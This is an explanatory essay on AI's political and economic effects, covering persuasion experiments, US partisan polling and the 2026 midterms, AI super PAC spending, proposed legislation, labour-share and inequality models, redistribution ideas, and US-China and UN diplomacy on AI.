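AI could deepen or reduce these divisions. In the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI, Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who disagreed at the start. Training a model to persuade and telling it to pack its answers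 with facts made it more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Views of candidates are harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points.

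These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but they don't show that AI polarises people. The chatbots moved voters towards a candidate they opposed, which narrows the gap between the camps. Chatbots can also restore some agreement on facts. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot that flatters its users' existing opinions might do the reverse.

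Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on hostility more directly. They used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy, and for ten days during the 2024 campaign they moved these posts up or down in volunteers' feeds. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on the thermometer when the posts were moved down, and cooled by about as much when they were moved up. At the rate shown in the table, that is more than three years of American polarisation. Whoever runs a feed can evidently increase or reduce hostility, and a company that earns money from attention may prefer the angrier version.

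So far nobody has shown that AI changed the result of a national election. The Alan Turing Institute's security centre counted only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no sign that they affected the results. Experiments on AI persuasion don't contradict this, because they paid people to listen. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), only 10% of Americans had used AI, or planned to, in deciding whom to vote for in the 2026 midterm elections. If chatbots changed the votes of one in fifty of those people, all in the same direction, they would change 0.2% of the total vote, which could decide only a very close race. That figure would grow if many more people asked chatbots about politics, and a company that quietly adjusted its chatbot's answers would be hard to catch.

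### Whether AI has become a party issue

American voters have been uneasy about AI for some time, and the two parties' supporters differ little by the standards of American politics. In a June 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, the shares who felt more concerned than excited were almost identical. In a Gallup survey that year, large majorities of both parties said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The newest figures come from the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, which surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026.

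| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025) | 88% | 79% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |

The gap grows from one point to 22 down the table, but the questions differ, so this doesn't prove that AI is becoming partisan. One real sign of movement is that Republicans were the more worried party from 2021 until the 2025 survey, but by autumn 2026 Democrats were more likely to want AI to slow down, while a Republican president argued against slowing it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump's reason is the fear that China will gain an advantage. AI could split the parties over competition with China, economic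 growth and environmental harm. Republicans in the poll were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to the first two, and Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm.

Supporters of the two parties largely agreed on the aims that matter most for avoiding a dystopia. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, with similar shares in both parties. Support for caution can also remain high when a poll question mentions a drawback. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

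Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. An NBC News poll from March 2026, which The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, found much the same, and the shares preferring either party were lower on AI than on any other issue in that poll. In a poll reported by Fox News (2026), where voters chose between the two parties, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error.

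Voters who agree about the aims of AI policy still disagree about the means. In the 2025 Fox News poll, they split almost evenly over who should oversee AI: the industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%). In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

Americans are also more worried about AI than most people. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. A government that wanted to slow AI would have voters' support in some countries but would have to win it in others.

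### The 2026 midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people tend to say that an issue matters when they are asked about it, and Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an analysis by the journalist Casey Newton, who says voters punished the Republicans for high prices, the war with Iran and corruption. Newton counts anger at the government's support for big technology companies and fast AI development as another powerful reason.

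Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. Many of these communities disagree about almost everything else, so the votes are the best evidence that opposition to AI can cross party lines at the ballot box as well as in polls. But the measures concerned nearby facilities that use water and electricity. Voters can oppose a data centre without having a view on superintelligence, and the company can build elsewhere.

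Much of the campaign money came from inside the AI industry, on both sides. It went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million:

- Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million. The largest network, Leading the Future, drew on the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and on OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered.
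- Groups that want stricter rules, or want to punish politicians who take the industry's money, spent $44.4 million. One network, Public First, received $40 million from Anthropic for its nonprofit arm.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, also finds that in competitive races most of the crypto and AI industries' money backed losing candidates. Gage warns against concluding from this that voters punished candidates for being close to these industries. Most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and many would have lost anyway.

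Public First's results are less encouraging than its victories suggest, because its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. It had backed candidates from both parties so that AI safety would not belong to either, and the losses leave fewer Republicans in Congress with a stake in the issue. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races. If voters come to see restraining AI as a Democratic cause, Republicans may turn against it for that reason alone.

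### From public opinion to law

Policies with wide public support often fail to become law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. They concluded that the rich and organised business groups have far more influence than ordinary voters. Critics reply that the middle class and the rich wanted the same thing on about nine in ten of the proposals, which leaves few cases for comparing their influence. This objection doesn't affect the 43% figure, which is low largely because a minority can block a bill at many points in the American system. In 2013, background checks for gun buyers had the support of close to nine in ten Americans and 54 senators, but failed because they needed 60 votes in the Senate.

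In a closer precedent that Newton describes, anger at social media companies after the 2016 election never led Congress to regulate them meaningfully, and judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. AI leaves less time for courts to do this. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from a toy to a world-changing technology in the years Congress takes to act. He wants the government to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to be able to block their release.

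The US Congress can act quickly on AI when the demand is narrow and nobody powerful objects. In 2025 it criminalised publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, in a bill that the House passed by 409 votes to 2. Limits on frontier models would be harder to pass quickly because they would cost some of the richest companies in the world a lot of money.

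The longest fight has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. While Congress hesitated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that make frontier developers more open about safety. Many companies reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but preemption without a strong federal law would leave developers with hardly any rules. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after Republican governors and child-safety groups joined Democrats in opposing it. Trump then pursued much of the same goal without Congress, signing an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

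Proposals for the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, range widely. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set federal rules for frontier models and preempt some state laws. Hashim expects a stronger law to pass early in 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Both sponsors are on the left, and the bill's chances look poor. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority.

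Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a defeat, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition. Since 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, a Republican who voted for such a bill could more easily justify the vote to constituents, but would still be defying a president who has said that slowing down would help China.

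## Economic inequality and control of AI's gains

AI could make a country much richer while most of the new income goes to the people who own the machines. If the gap between these owners and everyone else grew wide enough and lasted, it would be a form of dystopia. A smaller gap could still do harm, because a divided society may find it harder to agree on how to restrain AI.

### How unequal the world is now

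Income is what people receive in a year, and wealth is what they own minus what they owe. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026, gives figures on both for adults worldwide in 2025.

| | Richest 10% | Poorest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 53% | 8% |
| Share of world wealth | 75% | 2% |

Since 1980, the poorest half's incomes have grown by 1.8% a year and the richest tenth's by 1.2%, so the relative gap between them has narrowed a little. The incomes of the richest thousandth grew faster than either. The trend in spending is more encouraging. According to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*, the poorest half's share of world consumption rose from 7% in 2000 to 12% in 2025, and differences within countries now account for more than half of global inequality in spending. Gaps between regions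 are still enormous, with the average adult in North America and Oceania owning more than sixteen times as much as the average adult in sub-Saharan Africa.

Economists often measure inequality within a country using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For household income after taxes and benefits, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports about 0.22 for Slovakia and nearly 0.4 for the United States, with Chile and Costa Rica higher. Wealth is more concentrated than income everywhere. The richest tenth of American households hold 59% of the country's wealth and the poorest half hold less than 3%, according to a speech that the Bank for International Settlements published in July 2026.

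On those figures, a household in the top tenth owns about 100 times as much as one in the bottom half. The World Inequality Lab puts the ratio for adults in North America and Oceania above 520. These ratios depend heavily on method, because halving the estimate of what the poorest half own doubles the ratio. By either measure, half the population owns so little that it would gain almost nothing directly if income moved from wages to capital.

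### What happens when the labour share falls

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and software. In a hypothetical economy with a total income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, the poorest half earn 20% of wages and own 3% of the capital, while the richest tenth earn 30% of wages and own 60% of the capital. The table shows what each group receives if AI cuts the labour share to 30%.

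| Group | Labour share 60%, total 100 | Labour share 30%, total 100 | Labour share 30%, total 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 13.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| Middle 40% | 44.8 | 40.9 | 81.8 |
| Richest tenth | 42.0 | 51.0 | 102.0 |

If the economy doesn't grow, the poorest half lose 39% of their income, and the economy has to grow by 63% for them to recover it. If the economy doubles, they end up 23% better off, while the richest tenth end up 143% better off. So a falling labour share makes people poorer only if growth is too weak to make up for it, but it widens the gap between rich and poor either way.

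Economists disagree about how far the labour share could fall and whether wages would fall with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes two ways an invention can raise inequality. Inventors and their investors may earn far more than the invention cost them. The invention also changes the value of other people's work and property, as when a translation program lowers translators' pay and raises the profits of the firms that used to hire them. In the paper's model of machines that replace workers completely, more machines can always be built to do the work, so in the long run the gains go to the owners of things nobody can make more of, such as land.

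In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about wages. He assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute (computing power), and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. Workers are then paid the value of the compute it would take to replace them. Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of compute. If the economy has 100 units, labour earns half of all income. With 900 units it earns 10%, and with 9,900 it earns 1%. Total wages stay the same throughout, and labour's share falls because the rest of the economy grows.

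Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. If they fell that low, a group of workers could go back to producing things the old way and earn what they used to. The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Those workers would still need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that superintelligent machines could take so much of the scarce resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. His result covers only total wages, so an individual accountant or driver could still lose a great deal. He expects sudden losses if AI methods improve too quickly for limited compute to slow their use.

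*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the most pessimistic account of inequality. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow for generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, this check on inequality disappears.

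Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone's savings earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. But poorer Americans who own anything mostly own a house, which AI doesn't make more productive, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest an income Gini of around 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Ordinary savers also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

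Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. It does so only if capital keeps earning enough to attract new investment, however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, new machines have to keep earning 33% a year indefinitely. Otherwise investment levels off and capital's share of income stops rising, perhaps at 70%.

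That is a good objection to the forecast that labour's share will vanish. It is less reassuring about inequality, since the case in the table above has a capital share of 70%, which still leaves labour 30%.

### Evidence from payrolls

None of this is happening yet on a scale visible in national figures. The best-known early sign concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It compares jobs by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how many of their tasks language models could speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it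 had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% a year earlier.

Older workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The decline came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks once they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But they also argue in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that high interest rates can't easily explain the gap, because it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

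Other researchers have found reasons for doubt:

- Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Two years after ChatGPT, using a chatbot had changed neither pay nor hours by more than 2% on average. Young workers were losing ground in exposed jobs in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the decline.
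- Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used US public data and found a relative fall of about 16% for the youngest workers in exposed industries. The same industries had falls of about 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, when no chatbot existed.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in recent US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none.

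The Danish study is the strongest evidence against blaming chatbots because it is the only one of these studies with data on which firms use AI. But its records stop in December 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now. It is fairly well established that young people have found it harder to get into jobs exposed to AI. It is still unclear how much of this AI caused, and it would be premature to treat it as the start of the collapse in labour's share of income that Trammell and Patel describe.

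### AI as an equaliser

In many experiments, the weakest workers gain most from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer-support agents about 15% more productive on average, with the largest gains among novices and hardly any among the most skilled. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between good and bad writers on professional writing tasks. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which AI narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less schooling. Their skills had not converged, though, and the gap was still there in a later exercise without AI.

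Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *Equalizer or amplifier?* that computers widened inequality between people with more and less education but narrowed it between people of higher and lower cognitive ability.

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger questions whether these experiments imply a more equal society. One difficulty is that the effect may reverse. In Benzell and Myers's model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2026), better automation often reduces inequality at first and later increases it. Suppose a good writer who sells badly and a good salesperson who writes badly earn the same. If a tool then writes well for both, the salesperson ends up far ahead. An experiment on one task with one year's AI would not show this.

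Helping weaker workers also does not change how income is divided between wages and capital. In the example above, with a labour share of 30% and no growth, the poorest half would need 37% of all wages, up from 20%, just to keep their original share of total income. That is a big change, but it could happen if AI mainly replaces well-paid professionals. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper, give a similar explanation of the dispute over whether AI will reduce inequality. People who expect it to do so are thinking of the highly paid work it could displace, while people who expect the reverse are thinking of other channels, such as returns on the capital that the same professionals own.

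### Who has the chips, the models and the profits

A few companies control the most important steps in making AI. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used to train AI. Nvidia made about $73 billion in profit on sales of $130 billion in the year to January 2025. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI surveyed the world's known AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that about three-quarters of their computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China.

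A company that controls an important step may not keep the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, because competitors copied their work and prices fell. AI developers compete hard on price, and some models that anyone can download are not far behind the best. On this evidence, most of the gains would reach customers. But the estimate comes from an economy in which rivals could catch up, and a developer whose AI kept improving itself might stay ahead.

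People in rich countries also use AI more. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25% of working-age people in the global North used AI tools, compared with 14% in the global South. Income isn't the only factor, since the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were well ahead of the United States. The gap in use is easier to close than the gap in ownership, because a Kenyan nurse with a phone can start using a chatbot today, but using it won't give her a share of the company that made it.

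### How inequality could get in the way of steering

The most direct route is money in politics. Companies and investors who profit from fast development have spent heavily on American elections, as have supporters of stricter rules. There is good evidence that donors get more access to lawmakers. In a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the people attending were donors, members of Congress and senior staff came more than three times as often. Evidence that donations change how lawmakers vote is much weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that most showed no clear effect. Richer companies also have other sources of influence, such as the expertise lawmakers need to write AI rules at all.

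Inequality may also reduce trust. Bo Rothstein and Eric Uslaner showed in 2005 that people in more equal countries are more likely to say that most people can be trusted, and unequal groups did worse in Tavoni's laboratory game. The country comparison can't show that inequality causes distrust, since people who trust each other may also vote for more generous welfare states. Boxell and colleagues found no link between growing inequality and growing hostility between parties. Low trust is therefore a plausible obstacle, but the evidence for it is fairly weak.

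A dispute over who pays can defeat a policy even if most people accept its aim. In 2018 the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to cut carbon emissions, soon after cutting its tax on wealth. Drivers in small towns began the "yellow vest" protests, and within weeks the government cancelled the increase. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre later asked French people about a carbon tax that would return all its revenue in equal payments. Most rejected it, largely because they overestimated how much they would lose. People might similarly doubt a government that slowed AI and promised to compensate those who lost out.

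Slowing AI, however, would hurt different people than a fuel tax would. Shareholders would lose first, followed by construction workers and patients waiting for new medicines. Office workers who expect AI to replace them might gain. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people who lose from a technology and aren't compensated have good reason to oppose it. Inequality could therefore increase support for restraint, at least while the losers can still vote and strike. The greater danger is that a few large winners block what most people want.

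Poorer countries have a different interest. A clinic without a doctor gains more from an AI that can diagnose illness than a hospital in Boston does, so poorer countries' governments may see a slowdown as rich countries keeping them from catching up. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors. That is good evidence that those governments want this help, but not that they would oppose limits on the most powerful models, which few of them could build. Their consent to such limits would matter more if developers began moving data centres to the countries with the loosest rules.

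### Sharing the gains

Redistribution could greatly narrow the income gap if governments managed it. In the example where AI doubles the economy, capital earns 140, so a 20% tax on that income would raise 28. Sharing this equally among everyone would raise the poorest half's income from 16.2 to 29.4 and reduce the richest tenth's from 102 to 88. All the groups would still be much richer than before AI, assuming the tax didn't discourage investment.

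Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating people who lose from AI is efficient as well as kind. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be inventors or workers, the winners would now be paying the losers. Nobody sells such insurance, but a tax can partly replace it.

**Taxes on capital.** Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances, since people save less for their heirs than for themselves. But owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. With returns of 5% a year, the investor would have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the higher-tax one after about a decade. With returns of 100%, it would take a year. A country that refused to join a global tax could attract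 so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

Albrecht thinks even a worldwide tax would fail while wages still matter, because savers could respond by saving less, which would leave people with fewer machines to work with and lower pay. This is a serious argument for the next few decades if savers do respond that strongly, though a flat payment to everyone could still leave the lowest earners better off. The argument is weaker in the world Trammell and Patel have in mind, where hardly anyone lives on wages.

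Taxing land avoids both problems, because nobody can move it or make less of it. Korinek and Stiglitz's model points to this remedy, but Trammell and Patel note that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which is the most that even a 100% tax on those earnings could raise. A tax on spending might do better, since people are less willing to move abroad than to move their money there.

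International cooperation on tax has had mixed results. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they book them. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main parts of the scheme. The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI companies, thus secured an exception for them.

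**Public ownership.** Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state fund, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced employment. But a government with a stake in AI companies would profit from their growth and might become reluctant to slow them down. If several governments held such stakes, each would have one more reason to race. Countries without AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones, but only in those that are publicly traded.

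**Basic income.** A regular payment to everybody would reach people who lose their jobs without requiring them to prove that AI was responsible. Experiments have mostly tested small payments on top of wages, so they are weak evidence about a society that lives on such payments. The money would also have to come from one of the taxes or funds above. Kulveit and colleagues warn of dependence on the state, which is a reason to give people shares instead of payments that a government can stop.

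**Sharing between countries.** National taxes don't help a country that has little AI industry to tax. Rich countries could offer cheap access to models and computing power, or a share of the profits, if poorer countries agreed not to host unregulated data centres. The Montreal Protocol's fund worked on a similar bargain. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, is a less encouraging precedent. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and it reached one billion only in January 2022.

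Such promises are easiest to obtain before anyone knows who will win. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output. The pledge costs a company almost nothing unless it becomes one of the richest in history. A company that signed alone would still have less to offer investors than its rivals, so companies would find it easier to sign together. Courts would also have to enforce the pledge against a company that might by then be richer than most states.

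## Geopolitical tension and agreements between governments

Even if a country settled its internal disputes over party and money, it would still have rivals abroad. War and the fear of it give governments reasons to want powerful AI quickly and to doubt each other's promises. Governments had many such reasons in 2026, but the United States and China also began to talk about the dangers of AI.

### An index made from newspapers

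The usual measure of geopolitical risk (the threat or occurrence of war, terrorism and tension between states) comes from *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), by the US Federal Reserve economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello. They used a computer to search ten newspapers (six American, three British and one Canadian) for articles in which a word such as "war" or "terrorism" appears near one such as "threat", "fear" or "outbreak". They excluded articles, such as obituaries and anniversary pieces, that mention war without reporting any new danger.

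The index is the share of each month's articles that match, scaled so that the average for 1985 to 2019 is 100. If 3% of articles matched in an average month and 9% matched this month, the index would be 300. The index reached about 510 in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and about 320 in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The war on Iran that began in February 2026 is the sort of event that raises it.

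A high reading on the index means that English-language newspapers are writing a lot about war, which is only a rough measure of danger. A war in Sudan raises the index less than one that involves American troops. The index could also miss most of an AI race. If the United States cut off China's supply of chips and both countries sped up secret AI projects, few of the resulting articles would contain the words the index counts.

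Counting wars avoids the newspapers' bias, but it can't measure threats. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, more than in any other year since 1946, according to The Week's *2025 saw most wars since WWII* (2026). About 245,000 people died in battles and political violence that year.

### War and nuclear weapons in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Attacks repeatedly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In July the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that another six months of fighting could cut world growth from 2.5% to 1.3% (International Business Times' *Middle East Clashes Could Hit The World Economy* (2026)). The war also strained US relations with China. Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped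 Iran strike American forces, and Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. Beijing ordered companies to ignore the sanctions (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)).

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, also expired that February. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. President Trump wants a new deal that includes China, but China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each (The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the statement would not force anyone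 to comply (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

### Whether tension prevents agreements

Nobody has established whether high tension makes agreements more or less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. But tension can also stop talks, as it did in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Low tension isn't enough to produce agreements either. Governments made no new agreements with independent checks in the 2000s, when the major powers were often on decent terms.

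In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation that fits some of this. An agreement needs enough openness for each side to catch the other cheating, but that openness can also show a rival where to strike. Two states that fear each other would gain more from an agreement, but they would also have more reason to fear inspections. If that is right, a scare could produce a hotline within months, since a hotline reveals very little, while inspections of data centres might have to wait for better relations. The explanation is plausible, but there are few cases, and a different selection could point the other way.

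Relations between the US and China, the two leading countries in AI, probably matter more for an agreement on AI than the total amount of conflict in the world. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 despite the war in Iran. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much more serious obstacle. According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), in September a White House review was still holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If he released the weapons, China could suspend talks on AI, as it did with nuclear talks.

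### AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first big attempt to get governments to act together on AI was a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They commissioned a scientific report on the risks but set no limits on the technology. The report's later editions are one of the summit's more lasting results.

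At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made safety promises, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to link the public institutes that test AI models. China did not join that agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved to investment and access. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 governments and organisations, including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration, but the American delegation repeated that it rejected global governance of AI.

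The summit's official name changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Action" and then "AI Impact". More countries took part as the subject grew broader and the statements required less of them. That isn't necessarily a failure, because poorer countries had good reasons to want to discuss access to AI. But a statement that 80 governments can sign without changing anything does little to restrain the two or three whose companies are racing to develop AI.

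### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither may deal with military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States was one of two against.

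A scientific panel could still be useful. In the laboratory experiments, groups cooperated much better when they knew roughly where the danger began. Governments that distrust each other's scientists might accept a joint estimate. The panel would have to work quickly, though, because a yearly report on a technology that changes every few months will often be out of date.

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. ABC News reports that on 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face briefed the Council's ambassadors on the risks of AI. The briefing created no obligations, and it took place on the day Xi Jinping arrived in the United States, where the two countries with the most advanced AI were to discuss it without the other members.

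### The Washington summit

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series of meetings followed. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit by an American president in nine years, and AI was on the agenda. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* consulted American and other specialists, who were less sure what the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

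Xi's state visit to the United States ran from 23 to 25 September. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where the American side proposed that each country notify the other of significant AI incidents and be more open about them (*US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026)). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

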